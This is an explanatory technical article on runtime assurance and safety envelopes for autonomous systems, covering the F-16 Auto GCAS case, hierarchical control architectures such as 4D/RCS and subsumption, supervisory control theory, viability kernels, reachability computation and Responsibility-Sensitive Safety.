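# Behaviour limits at each level of a control hierarchy as runtime safety envelopes for autonomous systems

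## Why autonomous systems are given limits while they run

A runtime safety envelope is a limit on what a machine may do, which a separate part of the machine checks and enforces during operation. Engineers have built such limits into aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots. The limits matter most when the main controller is too complicated to prove safe in advance, as a neural network usually is. Under the general method, called runtime assurance, an unverified controller acts freely until it is about to break a limit, and then a simpler mechanism replaces or alters its commands. Many autonomous systems have several levels of controllers, with the upper levels setting goals and the lower levels carrying them out, and each level can have its own limit.

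### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented case in which the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student was training in an F-16 fighter over Arizona, with his instructor in a second aircraft. In a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, the blood drained from his brain and he passed out. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed an order to recover at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000, and at about that height a cockpit alarm called out the altitude. The student was unconscious and could not act on these warnings. At 9,000 feet, as the instructor called a third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled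 up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The pilot, call sign Ocho, says in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he had none of the tunnel vision that usually precedes a blackout. He woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for a second, then saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. The automatic manoeuvre had already begun by then. The instructor, in the other cockpit, could not tell whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the two men worked that out after landing, from the head-up display video.

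Auto GCAS software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile drawn from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the terrain is clear, then returns control to the pilot. According to Shapiro, the designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up during every low pass would be useless to them. The designers therefore let it act only at the last moment. They also gave the pilot a way to override it.

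The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives an official tally of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014 in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022), an Air Force safety official says 15 people are alive because of the system. He may have been adding three incidents with F-22 fighters to AFRL's 12 pilots. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, so a "save" is partly a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. A tally of saves also leaves out how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to pull up in time. Still, a dozen or so recoveries is a meaningful record, because flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for three quarters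 of F-16 pilot deaths by AFRL's figures. The US Navy is about to fit the system to two of its own types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS is a useful case for autonomous systems because it depends so little on the pilot. It calculates from the aircraft's motion and the shape of the ground, so the result is the same whether the aircraft is diving because the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Hobbs and colleagues infer that the same arrangement could act as a backup for a neural network.

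### Controllers, states and commands

A controller is anything that turns measurements into commands, such as the pilot of an F-16 or the cruise control in a car. A command is an instruction to the machinery, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the commands, determine how the system will move next. Position and speed may be enough for a car on a straight road, but an aircraft's state also includes altitude, heading, bank angle and the rates at which these change.

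In a feedback loop, the controller measures the state, issues a command that changes it, and measures again, often many times a second. This lets cruise control hold a car's speed on a hill it has no advance data about. It also means that a controller's mistakes affect its later measurements. A car that steers slightly wrong at one moment is in a slightly unusual position at the next, and after a few seconds it may be in a situation that its designers never tested.

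In a control hierarchy, several controllers share the work. In a self-driving car, for example, a route planner chooses the roads, a manoeuvre planner decides when to change lane, and a low-level controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Each controller, or node, takes commands from the level above, issues commands to the level below, and sends information about what happened back up. Higher nodes plan over longer periods. One detailed example of such a hierarchy is 4D/RCS, a reference architecture for unmanned ground vehicles.

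A behaviour limit is a bound on the commands a node may accept or issue, or on the states it may bring about. The car's manoeuvre planner might have a speed cap near schools, and its low-level controller a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. Any node can be or contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer who writes an ordinary controller chooses its rule and can explain why it is there. To build a neural network, the engineer chooses the training data and procedure, and the resulting rule is a very long list of numbers.

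Runtime assurance adds three roles. The primary controller normally runs the system and is capable but unverified. A runtime monitor checks the system's state or the commands against a limit. A backup controller, which is simpler than the primary and verified, takes over when the monitor finds that the system is likely to break the limit. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In the dive over Arizona, the student was the primary controller, the comparison of the flight path with the terrain was the monitor, and the roll-and-pull autopilot was the backup.

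Hobbs and colleagues use "verification" to mean establishing whether a system meets its stated requirements. Checking whether those requirements are the right ones is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

The simplest alternative to runtime limits would be to test the learned controller until everyone trusts it. How much testing that takes depends on how rare failures must be. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an overall goal of less than one fatal accident caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause such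 an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Suppose that failures come at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of flying T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a clean run so long that a controller with exactly that rate would manage it only one time in twenty:

T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / (10⁻⁹ per hour) = 3 billion failure-free hours

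One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly the required hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years. If a single failure occurred during testing, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. The evidence applies only to the version tested, so a team that retrains its network must, strictly, repeat the test hours.

Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, long before anyone proposed using a neural network to fly an airliner. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, and concluded that these models still require excessive testing.

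A looser target requires less testing. For a target of one failure in a million hours, 3 million hours of testing would be enough, and a fleet of a thousand vehicles could complete them in about four months of continuous driving. So the case against relying on tests is strongest where a failure kills people and the public expects it almost never to happen. Even the shorter test assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, which is hard to defend for a learned controller.

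An autonomous system has too many possible inputs to test them all. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different forms, and a vehicle's cameras continuously produce far larger images. Most of those forms are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can list the ones that matter. With conventional software, testers can try a sample of inputs and reason about the untested ones by reading the rules that cover both. A trained network has no such rules to read. It may handle two nearly identical images quite differently, in which case tests on one are poor evidence about the other.

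A proof would avoid the sampling problem, and some researchers do prove safety properties of neural-network controllers. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this work but judge that such systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. Runtime assurance leaves the learned controller unproven and requires proof only for a much smaller part of the system, made up of the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between the two controllers. That proof does not get harder as the learned controller grows, and it remains valid when the learned controller is updated.

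Engineers still need reason to trust the small part, and tests alone will not provide that either. Shapiro reports that the development flights of Auto GCAS produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the same reasoning as above, that record supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries. This is good evidence for a device that acts only when a crash is otherwise imminent, but it is far from one in a billion. The hope is that a flight path prediction and one fixed manoeuvre are simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, unlike a network with millions of parameters. Hobbs and colleagues intend the method to add to whatever confidence the primary controller deserves by itself, not to justify putting just any controller in charge.

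### The argument in six premises

The argument for runtime limits on learned controllers is that a small, verified limit keeps the whole system safe whatever the large, unverified part outputs. It relies on six premises.

1. **The harm can be written as a limit.** Someone can express the harm as a bound on states or commands that a computer can check. For flying into the ground, the bound is that the predicted path must not touch the terrain profile.

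2. **A monitor can enforce the limit on one node in time.** When the monitor acts, some available command must still keep the system within the limit. An F-16 in a dive needs enough height left to pull out.

3. **Limits on separate nodes combine.** If every node keeps to its own limit, the system as a whole stays safe. The F-16's developers met this question when they built a second system against mid-air collisions. A manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft can point towards the ground, and they went on to develop an integrated version that takes account of both hazards.

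4. **The monitor works from the true state.** The position, speed and terrain height in its calculation match the real ones closely enough for the limit to mean what its designers intended.

5. **The guarantee holds whatever the learned component outputs.** This includes outputs that no tester ever saw, and a component that presses against the limit all the time instead of once in a career.

6. **The fallback is itself safe.** The fallback is the action that follows when the system reaches a limit, such as braking, landing or stopping at the roadside. It must not bring about a harm of its own.

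**Conclusion:** the system is safe although nobody has verified the learned component.

"Safe" in the conclusion covers only the harms listed under the first premise. An aircraft that never hits the ground satisfies Auto GCAS even if it bombs the wrong target. A system can also be safe in this sense without doing its job, just as a car that never leaves the garage stays within the speed limit.

The fifth premise distinguishes this argument from an ordinary case for good engineering. Without it, someone would have to show that the learned component behaves reasonably most of the time, and the problem of the 3 billion hours would return. The other premises concern the limit and the machinery around it, which engineers can in principle examine before the system runs. The conclusion requires all six premises to hold at once in the same system. If one is false, the system may still run for years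 without an accident, but that record will depend on the quality of the learned controller, which nobody was able to verify.

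## Nodes, commands and authority in layered control systems

A limit on a node must act on the commands the node receives, the commands it issues, or the machinery that carries them out. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes all three in detail. This report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out control software for Demo III, an Army programme of experimental unmanned ground vehicles. It builds on NIST's older Real-time Control System (RCS), which engineers had already applied to coal mining, undersea vehicles and a postal stamp distribution centre (Dabrowski, Huang and colleagues, 1999, *Formalizing the NIST 4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture Using an Architectural Description Language*). The "4D" refers to a German machine-vision method that tracks the three dimensions of space together with time.

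### Inside a node

All nodes in 4D/RCS have the same four functions, whether they turn a wheel or direct a battalion. Sensory processing extracts objects and events from sensor signals. World modelling maintains the node's best estimate of its surroundings and predicts the result of a proposed action. Value judgment computes the costs, risks and benefits of that result. Behaviour generation chooses a plan and issues commands.

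Suppose a driving node has to get past a boulder. A planner inside behaviour generation proposes a path, the world model simulates driving it, and value judgment scores the outcome. If the score beats the best so far, the new path replaces the old one. This repeats until planning time runs out. An executor then carries out the best plan step by step while the planner starts on the next one.

The executor also corrects errors. At the actuators, which are the motors and other devices that move the vehicle, it uses this rule:

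u = a + k(g − x)

Here u is the command, a is the action in the plan, g is the goal state, x is the state that the world model predicts for the next moment, and k sets how strongly the executor corrects the gap between g and x. If the goal is a front-wheel angle of 10 degrees and the model predicts 8, the executor adds 2k to the planned action.

### Levels and planning horizons

Levels differ mainly in how far ahead their nodes plan, a period that engineers call the planning horizon. These are the values that Albus and colleagues suggest for the five lowest levels:

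| Level | What it coordinates | Planning horizon | Replans every | Shortest reaction time | Map range (resolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Individual actuators | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 ms | No map |
| Primitive | Steering, braking and speed | 500 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 m (4 cm) |
| Subsystem | One subsystem, such as driving | 5 s | 500 ms | 200 ms | 50 m (40 cm) |
| Vehicle | All subsystems of one vehicle | 50 s | 5 s | 500 ms | 500 m (4 m) |
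| Section | Several vehicles | 10 min | 50 s | 2 s | 2 km (30 m) |

The horizon shrinks about tenfold with each level down, because a plan at any level has roughly ten steps and each step becomes a task for the level below. The number of levels therefore grows with the logarithm of the time span. Ten minutes is 12,000 times as long as 50 milliseconds, and the base-ten logarithm of 12,000 is about 4.1, which fits the four transitions between five levels. The platoon, company and battalion are above the section, and there the horizon grows only five- or sixfold per level, up to 24 hours.

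Higher levels also have a broader scope and work with less detail, as NIST (2011) notes in an overview of RCS. No node has to handle a wide area and fine detail at once, so Dabrowski and colleagues can describe complexity as constant throughout the hierarchy.

The division also determines where a limit can go. A ditch one metre wide is smaller than a cell on the vehicle node's map, so a rule against driving into ditches has to apply below that node. A rule against entering a certain village has to apply above the driving subsystem, whose map ends 50 metres ahead. Reaction time matters too. At 10 metres per second, the speed Albus and colleagues assume in their examples, a vehicle covers 20 metres in the two seconds a section node needs to react, so that node cannot keep the vehicle from hitting a rock 15 metres away. The driving subsystem reacts in 200 milliseconds, during which the vehicle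 covers 2 metres.

### Three bounds on what a node can do

The first bound on a node is its command vocabulary, the set of named actions it can perform. In an example from Albus and colleagues, a section node accepts 14 commands, including PerformRouteReconnaissance and EstablishObservationPost. The driver at the primitive level accepts six, of which only GoTo and FollowLeadVehicle specify where it should go. Every level, down to the actuators, accepts E-stop (emergency stop) and Abort. A node can also reject a task if it lacks the knowledge or resources, or if a required condition is false, and it then returns an error message stating the reason.

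A vocabulary restricts the kind of action but does little to restrict its parameters. GoTo is an acceptable command whether the destination is a road or the middle of a river. The restriction also weakens towards the bottom of the hierarchy, where the actuators accept ExertForce commands of any size. Almost any movement of the vehicle can be produced by a sequence of forces, so a short list of actuator commands rules out very little.

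A section command can carry corridor boundaries and a speed limit as constraint parameters, along with preferences such as a level of aggressiveness. One of the driving subsystem's commands, GoWithinCorridorTo, specifies a position, velocity, heading and arrival time, together with left and right boundaries. In sample code for another command, which sends the vehicle to a hill crest, the speed limit is a separate field in metres per second. The receiving planner reads this value and should plan within it, but the field itself does not enforce the limit.

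Hardware sets the last bound. An actuator saturates when it reaches the most it can deliver: the wheels are at full lock, or the motor is at maximum torque. The executor's rule above contains no ceiling, so a large error produces a large command, but the motor delivers only

u_delivered = min(u, u_max)

for a command in the forward direction. Saturation works even when all the software is wrong. Its value is seldom the one that safety calls for, since a motor strong enough to climb a hill can also drive too fast on the flat. It also restricts the safety actions themselves. If the brakes can slow a vehicle by at most 5 metres per second each second, stopping from 10 metres per second takes v²/2a = 10 metres. From 20 metres per second it takes 40 metres, and no command can shorten that.

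### A reconnaissance order on its way down

Suppose a section of two scout vehicles receives the order PerformRouteReconnaissance along a road, with a corridor on either side and a speed limit of 10 metres per second. The section node divides the work between the vehicles and writes each a plan of about ten steps, one minute apart. It may decide which vehicle leads and which stretch each one inspects, but it may not change the route, corridor or speed limit.

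The first vehicle's node receives ReconnoiterRoute, with a start point, an end point and an arrival time. It writes parallel plans for driving, the reconnaissance sensors and communications, with steps about five seconds apart. It may decide when to pause to scan a tree line and whether to drive on the road or beside it.

The driving subsystem then receives GoWithinCorridorTo, with a goal about 50 metres ahead. If a boulder lies in the corridor, this node may pass it on the left or the right. The node then sends a GoTo command to the primitive driver, which chooses velocities and accelerations, makes small corrections to avoid ruts and keeps the vehicle from rolling over. Every five milliseconds, the servo node turns the result into actuator positions and forces, choosing only how to produce the movement that the levels above have fixed.

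If a fallen tree closes the corridor, the driving executor first tries to correct the error, and if that fails it runs a prepared emergency action such as stopping. The stop gives the planner time to look for another path within the corridor. If there is none, the failure passes up to the vehicle node, which can choose a different corridor inside the section's boundaries. If no corridor within those boundaries works, the section node or a human has to change the order. Each level can revise only what it was free to decide, so a limit set at the top stays in force further down.

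Radio links on a battlefield are unreliable, so each vehicle carries surrogate nodes for its section, platoon and company, which estimate what its superiors would order if they were in contact. When a node requests a new corridor, the authority that grants it may therefore be a commander or a program on the same vehicle. The upper levels of this example are mostly a design. By 2002 the NIST team had planning working at the vehicle level and below, but had built very little of the section level.

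### Hard limits and costs

A hard limit excludes an option, whereas a cost makes it less attractive but leaves it available. Value judgment works with costs, and the path planners in 4D/RCS search maps that assign each region a cost or risk of crossing it. In an example from Albus and colleagues, roads and open ground have a high cost when enemy contact is likely, so the planner keeps to the trees. When contact is unlikely, roads have a low cost and the vehicle drives along them.

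Costs suit a preference for cover, but they can fail as a way of preventing harm. Suppose a vehicle should stay out of a certain field. The route through the field takes 100 seconds and the route around it takes 400. The planner minimises

J = travel time in seconds + penalty for entering the field

The planner will cross the field despite any finite penalty if the detour is long enough. With a penalty of 200, the route through the field totals 300 and the planner takes it. Raising the penalty to 500 brings the total to 600, and the planner goes around. If a bridge on the detour then collapses and the way around takes 900 seconds, the planner goes through the field again.

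A hard limit removes the field from the search before the planner compares routes. This may leave no route, so the node needs a fallback, such as stopping and reporting failure. A planner with only penalties and no hard limits always finds a best route, even when every route is bad.

A boundary and a preference can look alike in a command. The hill-crest command includes a speed limit and a stealthiness setting from 1 to 100. The planner reads both as numbers, and only its code makes the first a boundary and the second a preference. Another parameter, acceptable risk, falls between the two. Its threshold is fixed, but value judgment estimates the risk compared against it, so an underestimate can let a forbidden plan through.

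### Who checks the node

Each executor in 4D/RCS has a check, similar to a runtime monitor, that measures the gap between the planned and estimated states. If the gap is close to zero, the step is complete. If it is moderate, the executor corrects it. If it is out of range, the executor drops the plan and substitutes an emergency action until a new plan arrives.

This check mainly detects departures from the plan, so it can miss a faulty plan. If a planner ignores the limit of 10 metres per second and plans for 15, a vehicle that reaches exactly 15 produces no error. Albus and colleagues also allow an executor to watch for exceeded limits, but that executor belongs to the same node and uses the same world model as the planner. If the world model places the vehicle in the middle of a corridor that it has already left, the planner and the check are both wrong.

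As a second check, the executor in the node above compares what the lower node achieves with what it was ordered to do. This comparison relies on status messages from the lower node and on world model contents shared by the nodes in one branch. The report's design for commands, planning and execution therefore has no monitor independent of the node it bounds.

Without one, the three bounds differ greatly in strength. Saturation holds whatever the software does, but the vocabulary and the constraint parameters hold only as long as the receiving node's software keeps within them. That may be acceptable when engineers wrote the planner and can inspect it, but it is a weak basis for a learned planner, and NIST soon moved towards learning. *Learning in a Hierarchical Control System* (Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, 2006) describes adding learning to the sensory processing, world modelling and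 behaviour generation of a small robot that had to cross varied terrain. In such a node, the corridor boundary is an input to a learned component, which may not stay inside it. The guarantee then depends on what the learned component outputs, so the fifth premise of the argument for runtime limits fails.

An engineer could fix this without changing the hierarchy. Commands between levels have a fixed format with named fields, so a small separate program could read each command on its way to the driving subsystem, compare the commanded velocity with the speed limit, and reduce the velocity or send E-stop if it is too high. To check the corridor, the program would also need its own measurement of the vehicle's position.

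Such a monitor would sometimes have to overrule a command from above. Antsaklis and Passino's 1988 design for space vehicles, described in *Autonomous Control Systems*, allows this. The level nearest the crew or ground station has the highest authority. Higher levels set the goals, and lower subsystems must clear some actions with them. However, the lowest subsystems that watch for failures and reconfigure the vehicle may act on their own for the sake of safety. Antsaklis and Passino also want the controller to protect itself against erroneous or invalid commands from outside.

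### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks arranged authority differently in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), which introduced the subsumption architecture. Each layer in his robot connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour by itself. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders, and the one above that heads for distant places that look reachable. The builders get each layer working before they add another, and the old layer keeps running unchanged underneath.

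A higher layer in this scheme interferes with a lower layer's signals instead of sending it tasks. It can suppress an input, replacing it with its own signal for a set time, or inhibit an output, blocking it for a set time. When the higher layer stops interfering, the lower behaviour resumes.

In Brooks's robot, the lowest layer has one module that steers away from nearby objects and another that halts the robot when something is directly ahead. The wandering layer picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, adjusts it for nearby objects, and suppresses the lowest layer's steering commands, replacing them with its own. It does not suppress the halt signal, so the robot stops for a wall even if the wandering layer steers toward it.

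The halt works as a limit because no higher layer is connected to the wire that carries it. The steering reflex lacks this protection, so a faulty wandering layer could replace its heading with one straight towards an obstacle. Subsumption copes well when a higher layer stops sending signals but poorly when it sends bad ones, so a safety reflex needs a path to the motors that no higher layer can suppress.

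Albus and colleagues, from a rival school, object that such architectures react only to immediate sensor feedback and do not combine it over time or with prior knowledge. This criticism fits the lowest layers best, since Brooks reserved some of the higher layers for building maps and making plans. A halt reflex may benefit from not relying on a world model, because an error in the model then cannot disable the reflex.

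### Events that no supervisor can forbid

In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham supplied a test for whether a limit is enforceable, which NIST's hierarchy and Brooks's layers lack. Their theory covers systems that change through distinct events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and, after each one, may disable some of those that could come next. It can disable controllable events, such as a start, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, and it cannot force any event to occur.

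In an example factory, machine 1 makes a part and drops it into a buffer with room for one. When machine 2 is ready, it removes the part from the buffer. Starting machine 1 is controllable, but once it is working, its finishing is uncontrollable, and it drops the part whether or not the buffer has room. The limit is that the buffer must never overflow.

| Machine 1 | Buffer | Is the limit broken? | If machine 1 acts next |
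|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Empty | No | It starts, which is controllable |
| Working | Empty | No | It finishes and fills the buffer |
| Idle | Full | No | It starts, which is controllable |
| Working | Full | No | It finishes and the buffer overflows |

None of the four situations breaks the limit, but in the last one the supervisor has already lost control of the outcome. Machine 2 may remove the waiting part in time, but the supervisor cannot make it do so or stop machine 1 from finishing. A supervisor that steps in only when the next event would break the limit is too late here, because it cannot disable that event.

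Ramadge and Wonham turn this into a condition. Let s be any sequence of events that the limit allows, and let e be an uncontrollable event that could physically come next. The limit is enforceable only if it also allows s followed by e. The buffer rule fails this test because it allows "start, finish, start" while the first part waits in the buffer, but "finish" can come next and cause an overflow, which the rule forbids.

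The remedy is a stricter limit that forbids machine 1 to start while the buffer is full. This limit passes the test because it never lets the factory reach the fourth situation, but it sometimes keeps machine 1 idle when machine 2 would have cleared the buffer soon enough. The theory guarantees that there is a least restrictive limit among all the stricter ones that pass the test, and in this example it is the limit given here.

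Sometimes even that limit allows no behaviour. If a worker loads and starts machine 1 by hand, starting becomes uncontrollable as well, and no supervisor can prevent an overflow. Adding an emergency stop that halts machine 1 in the middle of a job makes finishing preventable, so the original limit becomes enforceable. For the same reason, it matters that every level in 4D/RCS accepts E-stop, although a moving vehicle still needs distance to stop.

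A pedestrian stepping into the road and a burst tyre are both uncontrollable events for a car. A limit on a vehicle has to leave room for such events before they happen, just as the factory has to hold machine 1 back while the buffer is full.

### Levels in current robots

Robot builders still divide control by scope, but learned components now occupy levels where engineers used to write the rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reflects this division in its chapters. One covers physical agents, which represent goals, break tasks down and recover from failures. Another covers foundation models (large networks trained for many tasks) for manipulation, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A third covers foundation models for whole-body motor control, including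 motor controllers that take commands. The monograph also covers how computing is divided among the robot, nearby "edge" computers and the cloud.

The agent's role corresponds roughly to the vehicle and section levels of 4D/RCS, and the motor controller's to the primitive and servo levels. A monitor between two of these levels can only check commands in a form it can read. If the upper model sends a target speed or a hand position, a small program can compare it with a limit. If it sends a list of numbers that only the two networks can decode, the program has no speed or position to check. Closer to the motors, the commands are again physical quantities such as joint angles and torques, which a monitor can read regardless of the format used at higher levels.

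## What a safety envelope is and which harms it can describe

A monitor that reads a speed or a joint angle still needs a limit to compare it with, and the harm itself makes a poor limit. If a car's rule is "do not touch the wall", a monitor can detect a violation only on impact. A workable limit, like the stricter buffer rule in the factory, has to exclude some states in which no harm has occurred yet.

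### From rules to envelopes

The constraint set contains every state that satisfies all the safety rules at this moment. Engineers write each rule as a function φ of the state, which is zero or positive when the state satisfies the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, where φ is the distance between them in metres minus 30. At 31 metres the pair is in the constraint set, even if the rear aircraft is closing too fast to turn away.

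A safe set, or safety envelope, contains only states within the constraint set from which some available action can keep the rules unbroken from then on. If a vehicle could avoid a crash only by braking harder than it can, its state is outside the envelope, even if it has not yet broken a rule.

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once in the set, stays there for as long as that controller runs it. Invariance depends on both the set and the controller. For example, a car whose controller brakes hard can stay within a set of states that it would leave under a controller that brakes more gently.

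The viability kernel is the largest achievable safe set, and it contains every state from which harm can still be avoided. A system inside the constraint set but outside the kernel has not yet broken a rule, but it will break one later whatever command it receives.

In symbols, x(t) is the state at time t, and ∈ means "is in":

Constraint set: C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}

Forward invariance of a set S: if x(0) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

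Viability kernel: K = {x : some available series of commands keeps x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0}

A safe set S must lie inside C, and some available controller must be able to make S forward invariant. Every safe set therefore lies inside K. K can be very hard to compute, so engineers often use a smaller safe set. The system is still safe, but the monitor interrupts the primary controller more often than necessary. An envelope that extends beyond K is worse, because it includes states from which harm is certain.

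### A car approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues work out the viability kernel for a car driving straight at a wall. The position x₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, so the rule is x₁ ≤ 0. The speed towards the wall is x₂, and the acceleration u can take any value from −1 to 1, in simplified units. With full braking the car needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop, and the distance it has is −x₁. Doubling both and subtracting gives

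h = −2x₁ − x₂², for x₂ above 0

The car is in the viability kernel when h is zero or positive. (If the car is standing still or reversing, it is safe anywhere in front of the wall, and h is −x₁.) At x₁ = −2, h reaches zero at a speed of 2, so 2 is the greatest safe speed there.

| Speed at x₁ = −2 | h | Distance needed to stop | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.76 | 1.62 | Stops 0.38 short of the wall |
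| 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 | Stops exactly at the wall |
| 2.2 | −0.84 | 2.42 | Hits the wall at a speed of 0.92 |

At a speed of 2.2 the car is still two units from the wall and has hit nothing, but a crash is inevitable.

By Nagumo's theorem, engineers can confirm that a set like this is invariant by checking only its boundary, provided that the boundary is smooth. At every point where h = 0, some available command must keep h from falling. For the moving car, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Full braking (u = −1) holds h constant, and any gentler command makes it fall. Full braking is therefore the only safe command on the boundary, while a car well inside can accelerate, coast or brake for a while. This means a monitor can leave the primary controller's commands unchanged in the interior and correct them or switch controllers only near the boundary.

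### The envelope is only as good as its model

The brakes from the previous section slow a vehicle by 5 metres per second each second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) stops in 40 metres. If 0.2 seconds pass between detecting the wall and braking, the car covers another 4 metres, so the envelope must start at least 44 metres from the wall. On a wet road with half the grip, the braking distance doubles to 80 metres, and the total is 84 metres.

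Suppose the engineers calculated the envelope for a dry road, but the road is wet. The monitor triggers full braking 44 metres from the wall. After the delay, 40 metres remain, and the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 2.5 × 40), or about 14 metres per second. No part of the system malfunctioned and the proof contained no mistake, but the proof assumed a dry road.

A model can also be wrong about the machine itself. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of constructing an envelope for a small simulated vehicle on a race track. One standard method, the high-order control barrier function, derives a function like h from the distance to the edge of the track. The resulting set included many states outside the true viability kernel, because the method ignores the limits on how hard the vehicle can accelerate or turn. In the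 example of the car and the wall, the same omission would mean assuming that the brakes are unlimited in strength, so every speed would count as safe at every distance.

### Computing the envelope in advance or on the move

An explicit envelope is a function or table that engineers compute before the system runs. During operation the monitor only looks up h for the current state, which takes almost no time. Finding h is difficult, since few systems are simple enough for a formula like the one for the car.

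The most general method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far the state x is from breaking a rule and is negative when a rule is already broken. The method then finds the largest safety margin that any commands can preserve:

V(x) = the highest value, over all available commands, of the lowest l(x(t)) that occurs from now on

The viability kernel consists of the states where V is zero or positive. To calculate V, a computer divides the range of each state variable into steps and solves the problem at every point of the resulting grid. The race-track vehicle of Wang and colleagues has five state variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate). Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. As expected, the computed safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises. But a sixth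 variable with 50 steps would raise the number of points to about 8 billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, while the motion of a rigid aircraft alone requires twelve.

These computations have typically taken minutes to hours, according to Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. Engineers therefore computed the envelope once and used it for the whole mission, even if the wind or the obstacles changed. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that recomputes the envelope during operation. It solved a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second on a workstation and 66 times a second on a small computer of the kind robots carry. These results supersede the view in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) that grid methods are impractical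 in real time, at least for problems with two to four variables. The grid still grows just as fast with each added variable.

An implicit envelope avoids the grid. At each moment, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over now. The current state is in the envelope if the simulated system breaks no rule on the way and ends in a backup set, a small region that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. For a simulation lasting T seconds and a backup set B, the envelope is

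S = {x : under the backup controller, x(t) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and x(T) ∈ B}

Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a system of this kind, since it does not have to store every combination of altitude, speed, attitude and terrain from which an F-16 can recover. New information is also easy to include, because the next simulation can use it.

This method requires a simulation in every control cycle, and the envelope includes only states from which the backup manoeuvre can keep the system safe. If a car could avoid an obstacle by swerving but its backup controller only brakes, the states that require a swerve fall outside the envelope. Prediction errors also grow with the length of the simulation. The computer checks the simulated path only at separate instants, so it could miss a narrow post between checks. At 20 metres per second with a check every tenth of a second, the car moves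 2 metres between checks. Engineers can reduce this risk by using shorter time steps or adding a margin around each obstacle.

The two methods work well together. If engineers compute a larger backup set in advance, the simulated manoeuvre reaches it sooner, so the prediction can be shorter.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A wall stays where it is, but a car in traffic also needs an envelope that allows for what other drivers may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published such an envelope under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

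d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_r or more. The front car brakes at b_f or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

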